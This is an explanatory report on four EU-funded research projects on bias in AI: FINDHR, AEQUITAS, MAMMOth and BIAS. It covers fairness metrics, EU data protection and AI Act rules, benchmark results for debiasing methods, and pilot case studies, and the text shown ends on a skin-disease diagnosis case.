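# Horizon Europe projects on bias and fairness in AI: FINDHR, AEQUITAS and MAMMOth

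## The EU call, the projects it funded, and the concepts and law behind them

FINDHR, AEQUITAS, MAMMOth and BIAS are European research projects on discrimination by AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or checks a face against an identity document. All four began in November 2022 with European Union funding. BIAS was due to end in October 2026, and the other three ran until October 2025. Here, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people. Much of it comes from past decisions. For example, software that learns from an employer's old decisions tends to learn the employer's old preferences too.

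### The call for proposals

Horizon Europe is the EU's research and innovation funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Its Cluster 4, "Digital, Industry and Space", belongs to the part of the programme on global challenges and industrial competitiveness (Leiden University, *Horizon Europe funding for eLaw on project BIAS to mitigate diversity biases*, 2022).

In 2021 the European Commission invited proposals under this cluster on the topic HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-24. The official text appears under the title *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)* in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of EU research. RIA stands for "research and innovation action", a type of grant. According to the text, bias arises in training data, in algorithms and in the interpretation of results. For example, if a company has mostly hired men, the training data for a tool that ranks its job applicants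 will reflect that pattern. The algorithm can add further bias when it minimises total error, because mistakes about a small group add little to the total. A recruiter can also misread a sound output, for instance by treating a score for resemblance to past hires as a score for ability.

The call covered recommender and personalisation systems, algorithmic decision-making, and surveillance software, including facial recognition. Applicants could work on more than one of these and had to say where in society people would use the result. They had to develop methods to detect and reduce bias, and standard procedures for assessing it. These procedures had to take account of intersectionality, the way gender, ethnicity, age and other identities combine into particular forms of disadvantage or privilege. The Commission also wanted training courses that would reach AI practitioners with no prior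 interest in the subject. Marginalised groups were to take part in design and development.

The Commission asked for tests on real-life data, in line with EU data protection law. This demand was harder to meet than it looks because that law restricts the data that show discrimination.

The projects had to reach at least technology readiness level 5–6, on a scale from 1, where researchers have observed a technology's basic principles, to 9, where a complete system has been proven in actual operation. At level 5, a team has validated the technology in an environment like the one where people will use it, and at level 6 it has demonstrated the technology there. So the Commission was paying for working demonstrations. *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)*, from Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU digital funding, lists the first outcome the Commission hoped for as greater "availability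 and deployment" of unbiased AI across industry. That outcome is a slightly odd match for the required readiness level, which is probably the fairer standard for judging projects of three or four years.

The Commission had received 24 proposals by the deadline of 21 October 2021, for an indicative budget of €10 million. According to Ideal-ist, only one other topic in the same €206 million call drew more proposals. Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, in its summary *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)*, gives the expected EU contribution as €3–3.5 million per project, so the budget would fund about three.

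### The four projects

FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation) studied hiring software. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* lists Carlos Castillo of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona as the project's coordinator. The project had 13 partner organisations and ran from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *FINDHR*. The partners included the recruitment company Randstad, the online-marketplace company Adevinta, two auditors of digital services (AlgorithmWatch and Eticas), and anti-discrimination organisations.

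The University of Bologna led AEQUITAS, which ran for the same three years. The project aimed to create a controlled environment where developers and users could test AI systems for unfairness, with cases from health care, human resources and work with disadvantaged groups. The University of Bologna's *AEQUITAS* page lists Philips, the recruitment group Adecco, a Bologna hospital and the Italian gay and lesbian association Arcigay among the partners, and gives an EU contribution of €3,493,992.

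The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece coordinated MAMMOth (Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems) from November 2022 to October 2025. The team developed methods to address bias that involves several personal attributes at once. It applied them to lending, remote face verification and academic search engines, where bias can affect which scholars people find and cite, according to CORDIS's *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*. The EU contributed €3,392,476, according to the University of Bologna's *MAMMOth* page.

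BIAS (Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market) was planned to run longer, until 31 October 2026, according to the *BIAS* factsheet from Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), one of nine partners under the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The project's main technical goal was a recruitment tool that Rigotti, Puttick and colleagues call the Debiaser in *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*. It combines natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer, with case-based reasoning, which handles a new case by retrieving similar earlier ones and adapting what people decided then. Recruiters can inspect those earlier cases, which is an advantage, but the earlier decisions may themselves be biased. The researchers looked for bias in language models, in application letters and in the hiring decision itself. They also planned to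 survey at least 4,000 workers in 31 countries and interview 365 developers, employers, employees and trade unionists. CORDIS's *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market* lists publications up to 2025, including studies of labour-market bias in German word embeddings (the numbers by which software represents words), of bias in GPT models prompted in German, and of how human-resources staff see AI. These publications appear to deal with the tool's components and design. None seems to test the Debiaser in live recruitment, so they provide little evidence that it makes hiring fairer.

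The four projects also formed a cluster to coordinate their work on AI fairness. BIAS researchers published three papers in the 2025 proceedings of AIMMES, a workshop on measuring, mitigating and explaining bias in AI.

CORDIS lists AEQUITAS, MAMMOth and BIAS under the parent call, HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01, where topic 24 was the only one devoted to bias. FINDHR's grant number is in the same series as those of AEQUITAS and MAMMOth, which suggests that all four projects were funded under topic 24. AEQUITAS and MAMMOth together account for €6,886,468. Published figures for BIAS differ: Leiden University announced a grant of €4.7 million, while Ufuk Avrupa, a Turkish Horizon Europe website, gives a total budget of €3,796,065. The two figures may measure different things, since the EU does not always cover a partner's full costs. NTNU, for example, had costs of €1.41 million and an EU contribution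 of €1.11 million, according to CORDIS. Even with the lower figure for BIAS, the three projects other than FINDHR total about €10.7 million. If all four drew on topic 24, the Commission very likely spent well over the €10 million it had indicated.

### Measuring unequal treatment

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, ethnicity or age, for which the law restricts discrimination. Researchers measure unequal treatment by comparing groups that differ in such an attribute, and the result depends heavily on what they compare.

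Demographic parity asks whether groups receive a favourable decision at the same rate. For a shortlist and two genders, it requires

P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man),

where P(A | B) is the share of people in group B to whom A happens. Qualifications play no part in this. Equal opportunity brings them in, by asking whether qualified members of each group receive a favourable decision at the same rate:

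P(shortlisted | qualified woman) = P(shortlisted | qualified man).

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. An employer who shortlists 30 qualified people of each gender achieves demographic parity but not equal opportunity, because the list includes all of the qualified women and only half of the qualified men. If the employer instead shortlists half of the qualified people in each group, 15 women and 30 men, equal opportunity holds but demographic parity fails. As long as the employer shortlists only qualified people, no list with anyone on it satisfies both measures. Better software cannot remove this conflict, which results from the different shares of women and men who are qualified.

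Measuring equal opportunity also requires a judgment about who is qualified. Developers often take this from past hiring decisions or performance reviews. If those were unfair, the measure will be unfair too, and a tool can score well by reproducing a manager's prejudiced decisions.

Both measures can miss intersectional discrimination, meaning disadvantage that arises from a combination of protected attributes and may not show when a tester examines each one alone. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software produces these results:

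| Group | Applicants | On the shortlist | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Non-white women | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Non-white men | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The software shortlists 60 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, or 30% of each. It also shortlists 60 of 200 white applicants and 60 of 200 non-white applicants. A tester who checks gender and ethnicity separately finds perfect demographic parity both times. Yet white women and non-white men are shortlisted at half the rate of non-white women and white men.

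The obvious remedy is to check every combination of attributes, which is easy with two attributes, but adding more makes the groups more numerous and smaller. Six attributes with two values each make 64 groups, so 400 applicants would average about six per group. Small groups provide weak evidence. With 100 people per group, the gap between 20% and 40% is about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance is a poor explanation. With ten people per group, the same rates would mean two people against four, a gap that chance often produces.

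### What a tester may know about people

Filling in the table above requires knowing each applicant's gender and ethnicity. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories as race or ethnicity, health, sex life and sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

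Gender and age are not on that list. The GDPR's ordinary rules still cover them, but an employer may find it legally easier to test a tool for bias against women than for bias against non-white women. The restriction affects intersectional testing most, because it applies even if only one of the attributes is a special category. CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* records that FINDHR's researchers included this tension between data protection law and non-discrimination law in their legal work.

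The EU's AI Act of 2024 eased the problem in part. The act distinguishes the provider, broadly the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In recruitment, the provider is typically a software company and the deployer an employer. Article 10(5) of the original act let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But Article 10 concerns the datasets providers use to train, validate and test a system, and it gave no explicit basis for checking a system already in use. The act also requires post-market monitoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, under which providers collect and review experience from a system's use. Providers therefore had to monitor systems in use without a clear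 right to the data that would show some kinds of discrimination.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the act with effect from 27 July 2026. It replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The first paragraph of Article 4a keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The GDPR allows legislators to make such exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest, and the preamble to the Omnibus classes bias detection as such a reason.

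The same strict conditions apply to everyone who uses the exception. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit re-use, pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and record why they needed the data. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data, which raises the question of whether schemes in which an outside body helps with the measurement, including FINDHR's monitoring protocol, can comply.

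On a plain reading, this mostly closes the gap for employers whose systems are already in use. The second paragraph does not confine deployers to training, validation and testing datasets, and it specifically covers cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which happens in operation. Oddly, a software company that wants ethnicity data for post-market monitoring has a less explicit legal basis than its own customers. The first paragraph still ties providers of high-risk systems to the data-governance rules of Article 10, and the second does not mention providers. Regulators may read the two paragraphs together generously enough to cover them, but the text does not explicitly provide for this.

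In January 2026, before the wider exception was adopted, the EU's data protection bodies asked for it to have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, as National Law Review reported. The adopted text requires strict necessity in both paragraphs. The second paragraph creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer can decline to use it.

The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include recruitment software, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Tools already on the market by then fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 for years outside those rules, although non-discrimination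 law would still apply to it.

### Why a good score does not settle the legal question

EU law separates direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with that attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. Neither definition contains a formula or numerical threshold, so a court has to look at the facts.

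Fairness measures are averages over groups. A tool can shortlist 30% of women and 30% of men and still reject one woman because she is a woman, and the equal rates do not defeat her complaint. Conversely, an airline can justify requiring a pilot's licence even if the requirement produces very unequal rates. An employer who reaches demographic parity by adding points to every application from one group may commit direct discrimination, since EU law permits positive action only within limits.

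Intersectional cases are even harder. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice declined to find discrimination based on a combination of age and sexual orientation where neither ground was sufficient alone. On that reasoning, a white woman from the table could struggle with a claim based on being both white and a woman, because neither women overall nor white applicants overall do worse than other applicants. She might do better to compare herself only with white men, which is a comparison on sex. Whether a court would accept that comparison is a legal question that can't be settled from the shortlisting rates.

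## Experiments on benchmark data: MAMMOth and bias across several attributes

MAMMOth's researchers thought most earlier methods of bias mitigation worked only under narrow assumptions, typically with one protected attribute and with tabular data, where each person is a row in a spreadsheet. Real systems also process photographs and networks, such as who cites whom, and the people they assess have a gender, an age and an ethnicity at once. According to the project page of the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the project therefore promised methods for tables, images and networks that could handle several attributes together, and pilots in three sectors to test them.

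Much of the published evidence comes from benchmark datasets, public collections on which researchers compare methods under the same conditions.

### One attribute: how FLAC works

In CelebA, a benchmark dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, about 24% of the women have blond hair, but only 2% of the men. A neural network that learns to recognise blond hair from these photographs can cut its errors by using signs of gender instead. It then does badly on photographs of blond men and of women who are not blond.

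Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *FLAC*, address this with a second network that recognises the protected attribute. They trained it on FairFace, a separate collection of faces labelled by gender, race and age, and it identified gender correctly in about 96% of cases. The main network then trains on batches of 128 photographs. In each batch, FLAC selects pairs with the same hair colour but apparently different genders, and pairs with different hair colour but apparently the same gender. It has no gender labels for these photographs, so it infers whether two faces match in gender from how close together the second network places them. A main network that relies on gender to recognise hair colour places a blond man too far from a blond woman, and a dark-haired woman too close to a blond one.

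FLAC adds a term for these pairs to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L_task + α Σ (p − q)(log p − log q)

L_task is the ordinary penalty for getting hair colour wrong, and the sum runs over the selected pairs. For each pair, q measures how close together the main network places the two photographs, and p measures how far apart the second network places them. Both are shares of a total over comparable pairs. A pair adds nothing when p equals q and a positive amount otherwise, so the main network lowers the objective by placing a pair closer together the further apart the second network places it. The weight α sets how much the sum counts. The researchers chose α by trial for each task and used 30,000 for blond hair.

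So FLAC doesn't require gender labels for the photographs it trains on, but it does require them for a separate collection of faces. A variant called FLAC-B doesn't require those either, because it uses an ordinary biased network as the second network. Neither version removes the legal difficulty over special-category data. A network that infers race from faces arguably still processes such data, and checking whether the training worked requires knowing each person's group.

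The researchers compared FLAC with nine other methods on five datasets and ran each experiment five times. The table gives results for an ordinary network and for FLAC with the same basic loss. UTKFace is a set of more than 20,000 face images in which the researchers created a 90% link between gender and race or age.

| Task (protected attribute) | Accuracy on pattern-breaking photographs | Ratio of positive rates | Error gap |
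|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender), CelebA | 59.0% → 87.6% | 0.324 → 0.897 | 0.526 → 0.078 |
| Heavy make-up (gender), CelebA | 55.2% → 79.1% | 0.250 → 0.800 | 0.113 → 0.225 |
| Gender (race), UTKFace | 79.1% → 90.2% | 0.736 → 0.985 | 0.255 → 0.013 |
| Gender (age), UTKFace | 46.5% → 81.1% | 0.450 → 0.803 | 0.447 → 0.424 |

The ratio is the lower group's rate of positive answers divided by the higher group's, so 1 means demographic parity. The error gap is the difference between groups in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. The difference in false negative rates is the gap in equal opportunity.

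For blond hair, FLAC scored 87.6%, against 81.2% for the best rival that also did without gender labels and 87.2% for the best rival that used them. The fairness results are mixed. On age, the ratio improved a lot but the error gap barely changed. On make-up, the error gap doubled, which Sarridis and colleagues attribute to the familiar conflict between the two kinds of measure. They may be right, but the starting gap of 0.113 looks odd. The ordinary network got 55% of the pattern-breaking photographs right and, judging by its accuracy on a balanced test, about 97% of the others. Error rates that far apart should produce a much larger gap, so the two sets of figures may come from different photographs.

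The researchers also state that FLAC always reaches a ratio of 0.8, a threshold from American employment practice that has no counterpart in EU law. However, one version of FLAC reached only 0.759 on age. Their proof that FLAC can remove all information about the protected attribute from the network's internal representation assumes the ideal case in which training reduces both parts of the objective to zero.

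### Several attributes at once

FLAC handles a single source of bias, as its developers acknowledge, so it did not solve the project's main problem. The same team addressed that problem in *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at an IEEE/CVF venue in 2025.

BAdd is based on an explanation of why networks keep relying on shortcuts such as gender. When a network relies slightly less on gender, its errors rise sharply on the many photographs that follow the pattern, and the next training step reverses the change. During training, BAdd therefore adds features that encode the protected attributes to the network's own features just before the final layer. With these added features, the network classifies the photographs that follow the pattern correctly, so it has only the exceptions left to learn from. The researchers then remove the added features and retrain the final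 layer.

An ordinary network scored 25.5%, FLAC 32.4% and BAdd 69.5% on handwritten digits whose foreground and background colours both had a 99% link to the digit. The team also trained networks to recognise gender in the unmodified CelebA photographs, where lipstick and make-up both act as shortcuts. On photographs that broke the make-up pattern, the ordinary network already scored 86.7%, and FLAC raised this by half a point and BAdd by six points. BAdd's drawback is that it needs labels for the attributes, in the training data or in another dataset.

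The tests use colours, lipstick and make-up as attributes, and a further test, UrbanCars, uses the background and nearby objects in pictures of cars. BAdd's results are good evidence that a network can unlearn two shortcuts at once, but only indirect evidence about intersectional discrimination, because none of the tests measures whether a system treats, say, older black women worse than other people.

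*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, July 2025) compares 12 methods under one protocol and is probably the project's most informative experiment. The scores below are each method's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Each group combines a correct answer with an attribute, such as blond and male. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

| Method | Attribute labels for the training images | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
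|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAC (2023) | Not needed | 84.3% | 91.1% | 62.6% |
| MAVias (2024) | Not needed | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| BAdd (2024) | Needed | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Domain Independent (2020) | Needed | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| GroupDRO (2019) | Needed | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

MAVias uses general-purpose image models to describe each picture in words, picks out descriptions irrelevant to the task, and discourages the network from relying on them, so nobody has to list the possible biases in advance. In its own tests, *MAVias* (2024) reports 87.1% accuracy on pattern-breaking CelebA photographs, more than FLAC-B. It also leads FLAC by 18 points on UrbanCars, which is progress on handling several biases at once.

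Yet Domain Independent, an outside method from 2020, has the best score on UrbanCars. It gives the network a separate final layer for each value of the attribute. The team behind the comparison developed three of the 12 methods, FLAC, MAVias and BAdd, so a result that favours someone else's method is fairly believable. GroupDRO's scores are more worrying because the same team listed 90.6% for it on Waterbirds in the BAdd paper, 24 points higher than in the table. Different training settings can evidently move a method from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

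In *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020), Eirini Ntoutsi, Symeon Papadopoulos and others, some of whom later took part in MAMMOth, found no conclusive results on which method works best, partly because different methods pursue different notions of fairness. The question is still about as open. A convincing answer would have to come from a group with no method of its own among those compared, using something like the adaptable benchmark in *ABCFair* (2024).

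### Several tasks, and a test on later data

Some networks learn several predictions together, such as a person's income and employment status. Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *FairBranch*, noticed that making one prediction fairer can make another less fair, and called this bias transfer. Their method gives tasks with similar parameters a shared branch of the network. If the fairness corrections for two tasks in a branch pull in opposing directions, it subtracts the conflicting part:

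g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients, the directions in which each task's fairness term would change the shared parameters.

In tests against six other methods on American census data and CelebA, FairBranch had the best average in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, its lead in fairness over the next-best method was never more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers give no margins of error. Bias transfer still affected some tasks.

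The census tests are also interesting because the researchers trained on data from 2019 and tested on data from 2021. Average unfairness was no higher than in separate networks for each task, and accuracy was 3.2 points better. The benefit therefore lasted over two years, but within one survey and for one protected attribute with two values. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify, FLAC-B raised accuracy from 30.5% to 37.9%. That gain carried over to difficult new pictures, but it was far smaller than those in the face experiments, and it concerned objects and animals. Applying a method tested on benchmarks to a bank's own customers would be a much larger change than either test covered.

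### Measuring bias across many groups

With many groups, a tester has to decide what to compare before measuring anything. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, break this into four choices. Their Python library, FairBench, lets users combine them freely:

bias = reduce over pairs (i, j) [ compare( F(group i), F(group j) ) ]

The user chooses the pairs of groups to compare, the base measure F (such as the shortlisting rate), the comparison (such as a difference or a ratio), and the reduction that combines the results into one number.

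These choices change the measured bias for the four-group shortlist in the previous section. Comparing women with men gives 1 − 30/30 = 0, or no bias. Comparing all four subgroups with one another and keeping the worst ratio gives 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Comparing each subgroup with all applicants and averaging the differences gives 0.1. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recommend computing many measures at once and letting people judge which ones matter, since no system can satisfy every definition of fairness.

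The worst-case measure is unreliable when subgroups are very small. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 30% chance of being shortlisted, and ten of the subgroups have five applicants each. The chance that a given subgroup has nobody shortlisted is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is about 84%. The worst ratio is then zero and the bias score is 1, the maximum, even though the tool treats everyone the same. With an average weighted by group size, a subgroup of five barely affects the result, however badly the tool treats it. A tester would need a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, alongside either figure.

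Mitigation also becomes harder when the training data contain few exceptions to the bias. In the digit experiment, BAdd's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 69.5% when the link between colour and digit rose from 90% to 99%. FLAC cannot work at all if the training data contain no exceptions.

### From a data file to a report

The MAI-BIAS toolkit provides a visual interface to the project's methods and outside libraries. MAMMOth's catalogue divides its modules into dataset loaders, model loaders and analysis modules, and an assessment uses one of each.

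The tutorial uses a public file of bank data. The user selects a dataset loader and, according to MAMMOth's instructions, needs to enter only the file's address. The user then selects a model, which must take the same columns as the dataset. The example in MAMMOth's *Model Investigation* is a ready-made model in ONNX, a format that many machine-learning tools can export. A user can also skip the model and examine the data alone, but fewer analyses are then available.

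In the last step, the analysis, the user of the module for specific concerns picks the parameters of a bias measure, for instance to check whether a model is equally accurate for all groups, including intersectional ones such as black women. The toolkit then exports a report that opens in a browser, with a verdict and the details of the calculation. MAMMOth's *Our Analysis* warns about fairness-washing, the use of a good score to make a system look fairer than it is. The toolkit's flexibility creates this risk, since a user could check the shortlist above for gender alone and export a report showing no bias.

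The project also produced MMM-fair, a tool for tabular data with a chat interface and charts of the trade-offs between fairness goals, according to the Bundeswehr University in Munich (UniBw, 2025). *MMM-fair* (2025) states that the tool leaves the choice of fairness definition to the user and does not guarantee universal fairness.

### The three pilots

The pilots were meant to test these tools outside the laboratory. In finance, the team wanted to find out which attributes contribute to bias in credit scoring and debt repayment, and to build and test a less biased decision system. The second pilot covered remote face verification, where faulty software can shut members of minorities out of online services. The third studied how combined biases in search engines such as Google Scholar affect the visibility of researchers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

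Two project reports listed in CORDIS cover the outcomes. One summarises what the team found when it applied the toolkit and methods to the pilots, and the other ranks the results and assesses how reliable the pilots' methods were. The closing announcements, UniBw and CBN's *Horizon Europe's MAMMOth project concludes on 30 October* (2025), name the fields of application but give no accuracy or fairness figures, so they support only the claim that the team applied its tools in these fields. The bank example in the tutorial is a demonstration on a public file and does not test a lender's decisions.

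The identity-checking company IDnow was an industrial partner for face verification. Assessing its own project in *MAMMOth AI bias mitigation*, IDnow credits the toolkit with "clear technical improvements" in fairness and performance, but adds that the ultimate validation will be its value to business. IDnow's Lara Younes also worked with Moussa, Sarridis and colleagues on a 2025 paper about using face-swapping to create extra training images for matching selfies to identity documents.

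The project's publications relevant to academic search include Neuhäuser, Karimi and colleagues (2023) on making minorities more visible as a network grows, and Cartier van Dissel and colleagues (2025) on fair rankings from a limited pool of candidates. Both papers address general network and ranking problems that also occur in scholarly search engines.

### Affected communities and policy advice

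MAMMOth worked with LGBTIQ people, migrants, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities to find out what they needed from the tools. Its partners included organisations that represent such groups. CBN reports more than 30 workshops, five webinars, a podcast series, and exhibitions in Thessaloniki and Groningen. It says the workshops informed the tools' development, but gives no example of a method that changed because a participant objected.

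The benchmark experiments suggest that such influence had limits. FLAC and FairBranch rely on datasets that label everyone as male or female, which fits awkwardly with consulting LGBTIQ people, though FairBench accepts any number of genders.

The project's final policy advice consists of three briefs for EU policymakers, civil society and AI developers. According to CBN, the briefs propose ways to align technical solutions with the AI Act and strengthen fairness standards. The team also planned to use its evaluation of the pilots to suggest measures that could become the basis for changes in legislation.

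## Case studies with partner organisations: AEQUITAS and its test environment

AEQUITAS took the problems it studied, and most of its data, from organisations in its own consortium, including a hospital, a university, recruiters and Philips. It built a test environment around these cases. MAMMOth's clearest results, by contrast, came from public benchmarks.

### What makes an experiment controlled

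In an AEQUITAS experiment, a team first decides what fairness means for the system, given the law and the people affected, and chooses a metric to match. It measures the system on real or synthetic data, applies a mitigation, then measures again and compares the results. AEQUITAS's *Purpose and Scope* describes a set of "dials" for changing the data, such as the type of bias, the correlation between two characteristics, or the share of people whose attributes are unknown. The team can adjust the dials one at a time or in combination. Testing combinations matters because missing data may do little harm in a balanced dataset but a lot in one where a group is already small.

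The project aimed for technology readiness level 5, the bottom of the range that the Commission had asked for.

### The Fair-by-Design methodology

The first stage, Fair-by-Design, is a set of workshops and checklists and involves no software. The team chose different ones for different cases, as AEQUITAS's *Use Cases Overview* sets out.

| Method | What participants decide |
|---|---|
| TAIRA (Trustworthy AI Readiness Assessment) | Whether to use AI at all |
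| FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment) | Which design choices could violate fundamental rights |
| PSSA (Prohibited Social Scoring Assessment) | Whether the AI Act's ban on social scoring applies |
| FDCGM (Fair Data Collection, Governance and Management) | Whether the data under-represent groups or contain stand-ins for protected attributes |
| FMM (Fair Model Methodology) | Whether the code and the development process meet fairness requirements |
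| FOIM (Fair Output Interpretation Methodology) | Whether people can interpret the output fairly |

TAIRA has seven steps. Participants state the problem, define a solution, identify the people affected, check the solution against EU ethics guidelines, and put it through ethical tests, such as asking how parents would react if they knew about it. They then compare solutions and document their reasoning. FRIA starts from "triggers", such as running the system without human review. Participants ask which rights each trigger could violate and propose a remedy.

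The team tried both TAIRA and the FRIA on a system for predicting pupils' results. According to AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* to that case, participants found TAIRA clear but had only one solution to assess, with nothing to compare it to. In the FRIA workshop, they knew so little about the system's technical design that much of the discussion was speculative.

### The Information Flow Model

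The Information Flow Model (IFM) is a diagram of how information about a person changes on its way to a decision. Analysts build it from interviews. For each step, they record how a person or a program could distort the information and, separately, whom the distortion would harm.

Adecco uses software that ranks candidates for a vacancy before recruiters review them. The IFM analysis found that the scoring formula lowers the scores of candidates who live further from the employer, which can disadvantage people in remote areas and may overlap with ethnic or economic disadvantage. The analysts advised Adecco to remove or redesign this rule and to show recruiters the sub-scores behind each ranking. The finding is useful because it identifies a specific rule that can cause unequal results, which a fairness measure comparing two groups may not do.

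A trade union representative and a human rights activist also reviewed the model. According to AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* to the Adecco case, they objected to its definition of bias, which does not judge whether a distortion is wrong, but agreed that it revealed problems.

### The Experimenter

The Experimenter is the software for running the tests. Users answer a series of questions, and the software uses their answers to help select measures and mitigations. The code is open and a live version is online, according to *AEQUITAS Experimenter* (2025) by Women in AI, one of the project's partners.

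The Philips case on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) is an example of a complete run. The team uploaded a table of ages, genders and diagnoses from a small public dataset and marked all three as sensitive. The Experimenter charted disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' positive rates, where 1 means parity. The team then applied Learned Fair Representations, a method that re-encodes the data to hide protected attributes while keeping what is useful for prediction. The fairness measure improved and accuracy fell slightly. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* to the case presents these results as charts, without exact figures.

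In a second run, the team generated ten synthetic patients for every combination of gender and diagnosis. Disparate impact moved close to 1, which is almost automatic when each combination has the same number of rows. The team calls the dataset a "toy example", and neither run tests whether a Philips monitor works less well for women. Philips also generated synthetic heartbeats, but they carry no demographic data and the analysis did not use them. The FOIM workshop looked at a different system, a predictor of death in intensive care that nobody had yet built.

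### Synthetic data with a planted bias

With real data, nobody knows the true amount of bias, so a tester can't tell whether a tool that finds no bias is right. Synthetic data solve this problem because the tester decides how much bias to insert. According to Electronics Era, AEQUITAS's generator produces both bias-free datasets and deliberately skewed, or "polarised", ones.

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 women and 1,000 men, half of each qualified, and then relabels a fifth of the qualified women as unqualified. The share of women labelled qualified falls to 40%, while the men's stays at 50%. A sound diagnostic tool should report a gap of about ten percentage points, with a standard error of about two. The tester should also run the tool on data with no planted bias, to count false alarms, and on data with weaker biases, to find the smallest one it detects. If the tester relabels only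 one qualified woman in 20, the gap is 2.5 points and the tool will often miss it. Even a tool that passes every test may miss kinds of bias that the tester didn't think to plant.

In its case studies, AEQUITAS describes using polarised data differently, to find out when mitigation stops working. It reports that improvements stall in both the education and skin disease cases once a group makes up less than about 5% of the data. But 5% is about 4,200 records in the education case and 14 children in the skin disease case. How well a method learns about a group usually depends on the number of examples as well as their share, so 5% is probably better read as a rule of thumb.

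### Skin disease in children: the best-documented case

In *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images*, Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues (2026) used 8,000 photographs of 273 children at Sant'Orsola Hospital in Bologna, taken by doctors with ordinary cameras. The task was to tell nine conditions apart, and the protected attribute was skin colour.

The researchers cut the photographs into small crops that showed the disease. Software estimated skin tone from the healthy skin in each crop and sorted the crops into six tones. For the fairness measures, they compared the two darkest tones with the other four.

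The researchers checked the photographs by hand and found darker-skinned patients for only three of the nine conditions, with at most four or five dark-skinned children for each. They adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to each of these conditions and each of the two skin tones, using 14 to 29 crops each time. They then added the synthetic images to the training data and tested only on real crops. They tried three amounts of synthetic data, and the smallest worked best for their main network. The table compares the network trained with that amount with the original.

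| Condition | Disparate impact | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maculopapular rash* | 1.32 → 1.25 | 0.72 → 0.90 |
| Viral rash* | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Scabies* | 1.24 → 1.30 | 0.18 → 0.49 |
| Drug-induced rash | 1.03 → 1.00 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| Morbilliform rash | 1.19 → 1.17 | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| Polymorphous rash | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.56 |
| Hives | 0.96 → 1.04 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Lice | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.65 → 0.92 |
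| Chickenpox | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.44 |
| Average | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 0.76 |

*Conditions with synthetic images.

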